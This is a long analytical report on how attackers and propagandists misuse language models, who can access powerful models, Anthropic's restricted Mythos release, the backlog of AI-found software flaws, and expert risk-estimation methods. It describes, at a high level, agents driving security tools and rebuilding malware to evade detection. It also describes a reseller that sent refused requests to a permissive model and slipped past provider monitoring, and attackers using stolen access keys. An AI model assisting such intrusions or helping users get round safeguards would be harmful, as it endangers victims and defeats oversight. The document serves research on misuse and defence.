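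Goldstein and colleagues expected lower costs to attract more propagandists, and more kinds of them, and to favour firms that run propaganda for hire. They expected models to help writers who knew little of their target audience's language or culture. They also expected campaigns to become harder to discover, because investigators often recognise them by copied and pasted text, and a model can word every message differently. They were highly confident that propagandists would find models useful but unsure exactly how. They also did not know when easy-to-use tools would reach propagandists with no machine learning skills, though OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before they published.

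The forecast about actors has held up fairly well. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models. The operators were in Russia, China and Iran, and one was a commercial firm in Israel. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals among those who misused its Claude models. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) mentions election interference on three continents in the same set of cases. The propagandists in these cases are varied, but without comparable counts from before language models, we can't tell whether the group has grown.

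Evidence that the models made propaganda more effective is weaker. OpenAI found in 2024 that its services had not meaningfully increased the five operations' audiences. The models were less capable than those of 2026, but the result fits the Cornell finding that people could believe a GPT-2 story without changing their views.

Goldstein and colleagues' forecast that campaigns would be harder to discover is difficult to test. A propagandist who uses ChatGPT or Claude can avoid repeating text, but leaves drafts on the company's servers, where investigators may find them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can avoid repeating text without leaving drafts there, so even if the forecast is right about such people, there may be no recorded case to confirm it.

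### What the operators lacked

In 2019 OpenAI could not see what people did with GPT-2 after they downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often examine what users ask for, so its misuse reports can describe how skilled a user was and how much of the work the model did.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group that needed little help with skills. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and links it to the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its members connected Claude Code to openly available security-testing tools, which let the agent run the tools, read the results and choose the next step. Claude mainly supplied labour and speed. The *November cyber roundup* (2025) from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports Anthropic's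 admission that the model made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret. A beginner might miss such errors, which an experienced hacker can catch. The same roundup cites Google research that found existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still in a testing phase.

By September 2026 Anthropic was describing a wider range of operators. A Russian-speaking espionage group, at the skilled end of that range, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's own malicious software, and rebuilt the software when it was detectable. State hackers already did this by hand, but each rebuild used to take them time, which gave defenders some relief.

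The criminals in the report are harder to classify. Anthropic suspected several of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands payment. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing tool to search them for passwords and access codes that developers had left inside. He also exposed the address of one of his own servers and several of his own access codes, which suggests uneven skill. In another break-in, getting from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems took about three hours. Anthropic's explanation is that AI makes an unfamiliar system easy to understand, so an intruder no longer needs to know each victim's software beforehand. If that is right, the model gave these operators knowledge that they would otherwise have had to learn themselves or hire someone to provide.

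CyberScoop (2026) describes another of the cases, an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw.) The biology cases that Hindustan Times describes involved much more expert users, scientists in state-supported research programmes who used Claude to help plan experiments and write them up. In one project, Claude's later help was with editing the scientists' papers. The scientists presumably had much of the knowledge already, and Anthropic said it could not be certain what the research was for.

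Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It points to a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state operator, each of whom kept up attacks on many victims that it says would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic has no control group to check this estimate of what the operators could have done without AI. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, so AI may have saved some of its affiliates time more than it expanded what they could do. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical.

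In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Technical skill, one component of the score, had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of it, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues infer that the people who gain the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

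That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. If the gain from a model rises with skill, peaks in the Goldilocks zone and then falls, the correlation could be close to zero even if skill matters a great deal, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. The score also includes impact, so it doesn't measure only what the model added. And Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out many people who asked a few questions and gave up.

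The kinds of help the accounts sought are more informative. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used a model to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 used one for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Help with writing a program saves a competent programmer some work, but help inside a victim's network replaces judgment that intruders usually gain through experience.

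The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and middling skill using models during live attacks, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. A high score does not mean an attack succeeded. They designed the score to give points even to an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a dangerous exploit and had no intention of using it.

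### Faster and cheaper attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted much of this in 2025. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the agency expected only highly capable states to build their own AI models for attacks, and everyone else to use ready-made ones. It expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions until 2027 by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of threat. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* singled out attacks that exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes.

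On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to search for weaknesses and break in. Security testers originally used these programs to check their clients' defences. The most prominent is Artex. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers pair the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

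None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But the tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts immediately and cost little to run at scale. A forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual ways in, including leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a trade association's summary of the agency's annual review, adds that the NCSC had seen no use of AI in real attacks that made a new class of attack possible.

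Anthropic and the NCSC seem to disagree about whether AI gives attackers new abilities, but they are partly describing different things. The NCSC is judging attack methods, while Anthropic is judging how many people, and how much skill, it takes to use those methods on many victims. A hobbyist could always try a leaked password, but trying every way into a thousand companies, then finding the valuable data in those that were breached, used to take a team.

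### How much published attack information gets used

Software flaws are a rare case in which we can measure how often attackers use what others publish. Each flaw that researchers or companies report gets a number in a public register, the CVE list, and security companies track which ones attackers exploit. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the surge. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found a similar rate among flaws that AI tools helped to find, with evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

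Attackers may never use a published attack program. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws it logged under 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Many of the programs are useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), which describes how VulnCheck's staff review code posted as exploits, reports that fakes written by AI models are now common for well-known flaws. The staff most often reject a submission because it contains no exploit.

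The number of exploited flaws can climb while the percentage stays flat, so these low rates need not mean that publication rarely matters. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports counts from Google's threat researchers, and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports counts from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts the flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. The table lists these counts with the other figures. Its totals for published flaws come from CVE.ICU, a separate tally that covers both years.

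| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, first half of year (VulnCheck) | 194 | About 200 |
| Median days from publication to first exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 | 80 in the first half |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
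| Exploited flaws (CISA) | 245 | 283 by late in the year |

VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If its total of 1,363 counts the same thing, it added 868 between July and mid-November, or about 195 a month. The rate would then have more than doubled, while the percentage hardly moved because people were also publishing flaws much faster. VulnCheck may have become better at spotting attacks, so some of the increase may not be real. But the timing is consistent with the rise the NCSC reported.

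Google's researchers attribute the growth in their count mostly to attacks on serious flaws that vendors had already disclosed. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which can reveal the flaw. If so, AI is making attackers better able to use published information.

The share of published flaws known to have been exploited also depends on who is counting. CISA's figure is about three in every 1,000, roughly a fifth of VulnCheck's, and NDTV notes that evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. Neither rate is much help in estimating how many people would misuse a published model. Most flaws are in products that few attackers care about, and an intruder needs only one that works, whereas someone can use a single model for thousands of different tasks.

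### What monitoring misses

Some users try to avoid detection. Hindustan Times describes a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The service routed its traffic through the United States, used a channel on which Anthropic stores no content, and passed any request that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. In another case, an attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen in an earlier break-in, so the requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Because each company sees only its own share of such activity, Anthropic could record a refusal as a success even when the user got the answer elsewhere.

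Companies also choose what to tell the public about their own products. A developer benefits from appearing vigilant and from making its model look powerful, but has less reason to discuss what it missed. In the September 2026 cases, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on a model's output). Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. But restricted access to Mythos, or undetected misuse, could also explain why it found so little.

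Even complete reports of misuse would have to be compared with the number of attacks that would have happened without AI, which is hard to estimate. According to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025), the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) gives 80 for the year to August 2026. The number fell by more than half while attackers were adopting AI, but it depends on what victims report and how the agency classifies it, and the period ended just before the "marked rise" began. Annual swings this large would make the effect of one model release very hard to see.

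The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how an attacker uses it privately, because the attacker sends the developer no requests. Investigators can still study victims' records and scan the internet for attack software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running agentic attack frameworks on 8,105 computers. Some of these may belong to legitimate security testers, and investigators cannot tell from a scan how much the owner knows about hacking, whereas they often can from conversations with a hosted model. For now, the frameworks are noisy enough on a network that defenders can detect them fairly easily, but the NCSC warns that this may change if future versions prioritize stealth.

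## Access and usage studies: what researchers and defenders can use

Withholding a model to prevent misuse usually also keeps it from people who would use it well, including those who work on defences. Their gain from a release can be measured the same way as an attacker's, by subtracting what they could do without the model from what they can do with it. Studies of access look at who can get a model, what it costs to run, and what people manage to do with it.

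### Partners and emails in 2019

OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to four partner institutions after long negotiations. The Cornell researchers who tested GPT-2's news stories worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Zellers shared Grover, his team's fake-news model, less formally. He sent the largest version to researchers who wrote to him, because he thought defenders needed the model itself.

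Outsiders needed permission for access under both OpenAI's agreements and Zellers's emails, which departed from the way AI researchers normally share their work. Shevlane calls such customs "knowledge-control regimes", a term from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project for arrangements that determine who may see, use and pass on a piece of knowledge. Patents and military secrecy are examples. The main regime in AI is publication at conferences, and researchers expect each other to put code and models online so that anyone can check the results.

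The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Zellers on what defenders need. OpenAI had published samples of GPT-2's output, which researchers could use to train a detector. But the Middlebury team found that text from fine-tuned models is much harder to detect, which nobody could have learned from samples of the ordinary model. By November, OpenAI accepted that detection researchers needed the full version.

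Zellers gave up some control in return. Anyone can claim to be a researcher in an email, and a recipient can forward a file of weights. If each recipient had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four recipients and about 63% with 100. Leaks can also happen fast. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

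Sharing a model with four partners under contract is much safer than sharing it with a hundred correspondents, but four partners will think of fewer things to study. For GPT-2, the extra safety mattered little after August 2019, when the Brown students published their replication. It would matter more for a model that few outsiders could rebuild.

### From release to access

Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, had moved to Hugging Face by the time she wrote about the release gradient. The gradient replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access.

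| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the model over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app that the developer runs | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection through which their own programs can query the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
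| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM |

Outsiders can examine models lower in the table more thoroughly, but their developers have less control over misuse. Solaiman found that developers of large language models had become more restrictive since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly near the open end, while big companies tended to close their more powerful models.

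The levels do not quite form a single scale. A staged release moves from one level to another, and GPT-2 ended up available for download. Developers can also limit any of the middle levels to people they have approved. Solaiman considered such limits unreliable for downloads, since researchers share files within their own circles, but still thought them a useful barrier.

A model's level also says little about whether a particular person can use it. A downloadable model is more open than a hosted one, yet a student with a laptop can use the hosted one and may have no way to run the other. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, therefore separate release, which makes something available, from access, which depends on what people need in order to use it. They divide access into three parts:

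- Resourcing is the hardware and money it takes to store, run and adapt the model.
- Technical usability covers the interfaces and tools that come with it, the skill it demands, and rules about who may use it.
- Utility is whether the model's features suit the user, such as the languages it handles and how much text it can take in.

Most of these features help attackers and defenders alike. A simple chat window lets both a doctor and an unskilled fraudster use a model without programming. The framework lists things to check but gives no way to combine them, so it cannot show whether a release favours attackers or defenders. It is better at showing who cannot use a model that is supposedly open to everybody.

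### What it takes to run a large open model

In early 2025 the strongest open-weight models needed expensive machines. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needed 12 Nvidia H100 chips to run at full precision on the longest texts it accepts. At about $25,000 a chip, that is $300,000 before the cost of servers. A lower-precision version could run on eight chips. Full fine-tuning took 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 41 such chips, which would cost roughly $1 million. Cheaper methods adjust only a small part of the model.

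The open-weight Kimi K3, released in 2026, is harder to run. Solaiman and colleagues use a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it would take 1.87 terabytes, or 14 of Nvidia's larger H200 chips. At their early 2025 price of $32,000 each, the chips needed just to load the model would cost about $450,000. The recommended set-up has at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million at the same price. Renting 64 chips at $3 an hour each, roughly what hobbyists paid for the H100s in the nanochat runs, would cost $192 an hour, or about $140,000 a month. Actual costs depend on the type of chip and the contract, but they are far beyond the budgets of students and most university groups.

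For light use, paying another company to run the model is much cheaper than buying hardware. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output from its v3 model, while the chips to run that model privately cost about $256,000. Buying the chips would pay off only after some 230 billion tokens, even if electricity and staff were free. But the customer has to send every request to the hosting company. A hospital may not be allowed to do that with patients' records, and a criminal may not want to. The cost of hardware therefore falls mainly on people who need privacy.

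Running 64 chips also takes engineers who can divide a model among several machines and keep it working. Free software makes small models easier to run, and some of them run on a personal computer. The only versions of a large model that a person can run at home are often smaller models distilled from it.

A different group is left out when a model is less useful in their language. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1, not including Swahili, while DeepSeek listed dozens for v3, including Swahili and Zulu. A fact-checker in Nairobi would have found v3 more useful, regardless of hardware cost.

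Finding out who overcomes these obstacles is difficult. A developer can count downloads, but one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, and a person who downloads a model may never run it. The developer also can't see how people adapt copies on their own machines. Access through the developer's servers leaves better records, and in 2026 Anthropic chose that route for a model it thought too dangerous to publish.

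### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On Solaiman's gradient this is API access for approved users. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could end a participant's access, which Zellers could not do after sending someone the weights.

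Anthropic said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might not handle them safely. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated system and asking the model to find a security flaw. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker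 crash a machine remotely. In another test, the researchers gave the model flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine to exploit. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious type of flaw overnight and woken up to "a complete, working exploit". This is the part of the announcement most relevant to what different actors can do, because it suggests that the model could replace expertise an attacker lacks. But it is an anecdote, and the announcement does not give the number of engineers who tried or how often they failed. The engineers also worked at an AI company, knew how to program, and had colleagues who could set up the tools. A fraudster with no technical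 background would have none of that, so the result is better evidence about people with moderate skills than about beginners.

Money would also have limited some attackers. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. By RAND's budgets, a lone professional hacker could not have afforded a full search of a well-protected system, but an organised criminal group easily could have.

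Anthropic bases its case for giving defenders the model first on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI in the long run. In the short run, they think attackers could benefit more if laboratories release models carelessly, so a restricted release gives defenders time to repair the most important systems.

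Which systems get repaired depends on who has access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to give the largest vendors access first, because language models do best on widely used software like the software they saw in training. But the model is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing knowledge and use the model's reasoning for the rest. A small medical device manufacturer with access could do the same, which is a good reason not to exclude it.

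### The comparison with GPT-2, and the release of Fable 5

Journalists soon compared Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI, because its model had found real flaws in software that people rely on. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. It also quotes the developer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was probably warranted this time.

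Outsiders could not check most of the evidence in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead, it published hashes, short codes computed from each description, so that it could later prove it had written the descriptions by then. The hashes could not prove that the flaws were real or serious.

Anthropic changed its policy before most of the details appeared. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations. A week later it released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, and gave the vetted partners a separate model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 has filters for high-risk subjects such as hacking and biology, and when they block a response, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). An Anthropic manager attributed the timing to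 greater confidence in these safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that time, since it had planned in April to try new ones on a less capable model first. But outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

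Anthropic said at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran entirely on the new model's answers, and admitted that the filters might block some harmless requests. The overall figure is a poor measure of how often the filters interrupt security researchers, who are most likely to trigger them. If 3% of sessions concerned security and the filters interrupted every one, the 95% figure could still be accurate.

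For these users Anthropic created other routes. In August it put Mythos 5 into a tool that scans a company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that customers receive the findings but cannot use the model directly. Solaiman's gradient has no level for this. Customers need very little skill to use the tool, as with the ready-made tools that help the weakest actors most, and an impostor could misuse it much less than a conversation with the model. In October Anthropic expanded a programme for verified security professionals to three tiers, which differ in access and all have looser filters than the public gets.

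### How long the lead lasted

A restricted release gives defenders only as much time as others need to build a comparable model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Kimi K3, which anyone could download from the summer onward, completed one such simulation, but only once. In Anthropic's own tests, another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

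That last result is the least favourable to Anthropic's lead. It implies that attackers could download a roughly equal model, at least for one task, less than eight months after the April announcement. Irregular's tests put GLM-5.3 much further behind the best closed models. A closed rival could also have shortened the lead for anyone with an ordinary subscription, and Willison had pointed out in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. A lead of several months could still be very valuable if defenders used it to fix the flaws the model found.

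### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings. The ledger listed 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers.

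Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 fixes on the same date. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the figures differ because the larger one includes every flaw for which the maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the smaller one relies on each entry's status in the ledger. The choice of counting method affects the trend even more than the total.

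| Count | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has some interest in a harsh verdict, just as Anthropic has in a favorable one. The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers repaired, since a patch released quietly still fixes the flaw.

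Maintainers had fixed few of the reported flaws, even by the dashboard's figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by May and 5,087 by November. Over those months, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched just over three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458. That overstates the work, because some of the reports are wrong or trivial, but the backlog was clearly growing.

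### Information or the ability to act on it

In May, Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than on finding them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic had also confirmed many flaws that it had not yet had the capacity to report. This delay has its own drawback, as *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic told them.

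Anthropic tried to speed things up by sending reports without outside review to maintainers who asked for them, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out that way. Maintainers must then check these reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that many others use to transfer data, had already spent hours in May on five flaws that a report called "confirmed". Only one was real, and it was minor. Of 34 later reports that his project published, it rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

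More reports may not lead to more repairs. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and needs two hours to check each report and five more to fix a real flaw. If nine reports in ten are real, each takes 6.5 hours on average, and the volunteer fixes about 1.4 flaws a week. If only one in four is real, roughly the share curl found among the reports it had assessed, each takes 3.25 hours on average, and the volunteer fixes only about 0.8 flaws a week. Once the volunteer's week is full, further reports add no fixes, but better checking by senders could raise the share of real reports from one in four to nine in ten and nearly double the number of fixes.

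Accurate severity ratings would also help maintainers decide where to start. Garrity found that, among flaws that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, and the maintainers agreed with that level for only 51.3%. By contrast, the contractors who checked 198 reports for Carlini and colleagues matched the model's rating exactly in 89% of cases. Perhaps the results differ because maintainers know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, which is hard to judge from outside the project.

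Defenders with paid staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Other companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker, already public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this is partly because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It also says that the reports were recent and that it probably missed some patches.

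These cases suggest that a volunteer project was limited by labour, so a better model without more people would have changed little. Mozilla already had people who could act on the findings, so a better model helped it a great deal. The ledger doesn't show how common each situation is because, as Cornelißen points out, it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. It mostly covers the defenders with the least spare time, so judging the whole project by it would underestimate what access achieved.

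Cornelißen's own small project suggests that slower reporting might get more flaws fixed. It checked each of 120 AI-found flaws in 15 open-source projects and gathered evidence before contacting anyone, and developers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has a stake in the comparison, and nobody knows whether the method would work for 38,000 findings. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they could keep up.

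Money can pay for some of the missing labour. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced a $35 million fund in August, mostly in credits for using its models. Credits buy more searching and possibly help with writing patches, but they do not pay volunteers to check the patches. A patch protects users only once they install it, but Anthropic's count goes only as far as the patch's release. Owners of old medical or industrial equipment may also be the slowest to update their software, which Mythos was least likely to examine well.

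## Expert estimates and risk calculations

Researchers cannot give a new model to a state propaganda agency and observe how the agency uses it, nor can they run a trial on a model that does not exist yet, so they have to fill these gaps with judgement. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) explains how to assess whether bad actors are likely to use a given AI system for a given harm. Goldstein and Sastry had both worked on the 2023 forecast about language models and propaganda.

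### Plausibility, performance and observed use

The framework is named after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Before starting, researchers must choose which harms to investigate, for example by asking specialists or studying how people misused earlier technology. They learn nothing about a misuse that nobody thought of. Goldstein and Sastry's example is an AI voice that breaks into air traffic control radio and causes crashes.

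At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether the system can do the harmful task even once. They usually do this by red-teaming, which means acting as an adversary and trying to get the harmful result. One success is enough to show that the misuse is plausible, but failure proves little, because a better prompt or extra software might have worked. In one study, adding "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, in which testers also treat the misuse as plausible if a system comes close, since further training might let it succeed.

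The performance stage covers how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task compared with the alternatives. The 2023 classroom exercise, in which chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, impressed policymakers but did not reach this stage because it had no control group.

Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories, and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. Because the offices were dealing with their ordinary mail, this is better evidence of what fake constituents could achieve than a survey about how credible a text seems. But the senders were academics, so the result doesn't show whether a lobbying firm or foreign government would bother, which depends partly on cost. Micah Musser modelled how much a propagandist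 would save by using a language model, given the share of its output that is usable and the chance that somebody discovers the campaign.

At the last stage, investigators look at who uses the system, for what and how often. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the need for this with a mistake from the 1980s. US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing. Testing the software would not have shown the analysts that they had the wrong actor and the wrong use.

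The framework organizes the evidence but has no rule for combining it. A laboratory could know that a model writes good malware, that it saves some users time and that Anthropic has banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking, without knowing how much harm to expect.

### From a test score to a probability

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has asked experts to make that last step explicit. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined one step of a criminal gang's attack on a large American company, creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%. Security experts then estimated how much an AI model of a given ability would raise it.

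The researchers measured ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the gang's model could solve. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle, answering alone, discussing their reasons in one of two groups, and then answering again.

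On average, the experts thought the models of the time would raise the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the whole test would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed, as their final answers for the first four puzzles show.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A's estimates | Group B's estimates |
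|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Groups A and B had the same test results but disagreed about how useful the model would be to criminal gangs. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

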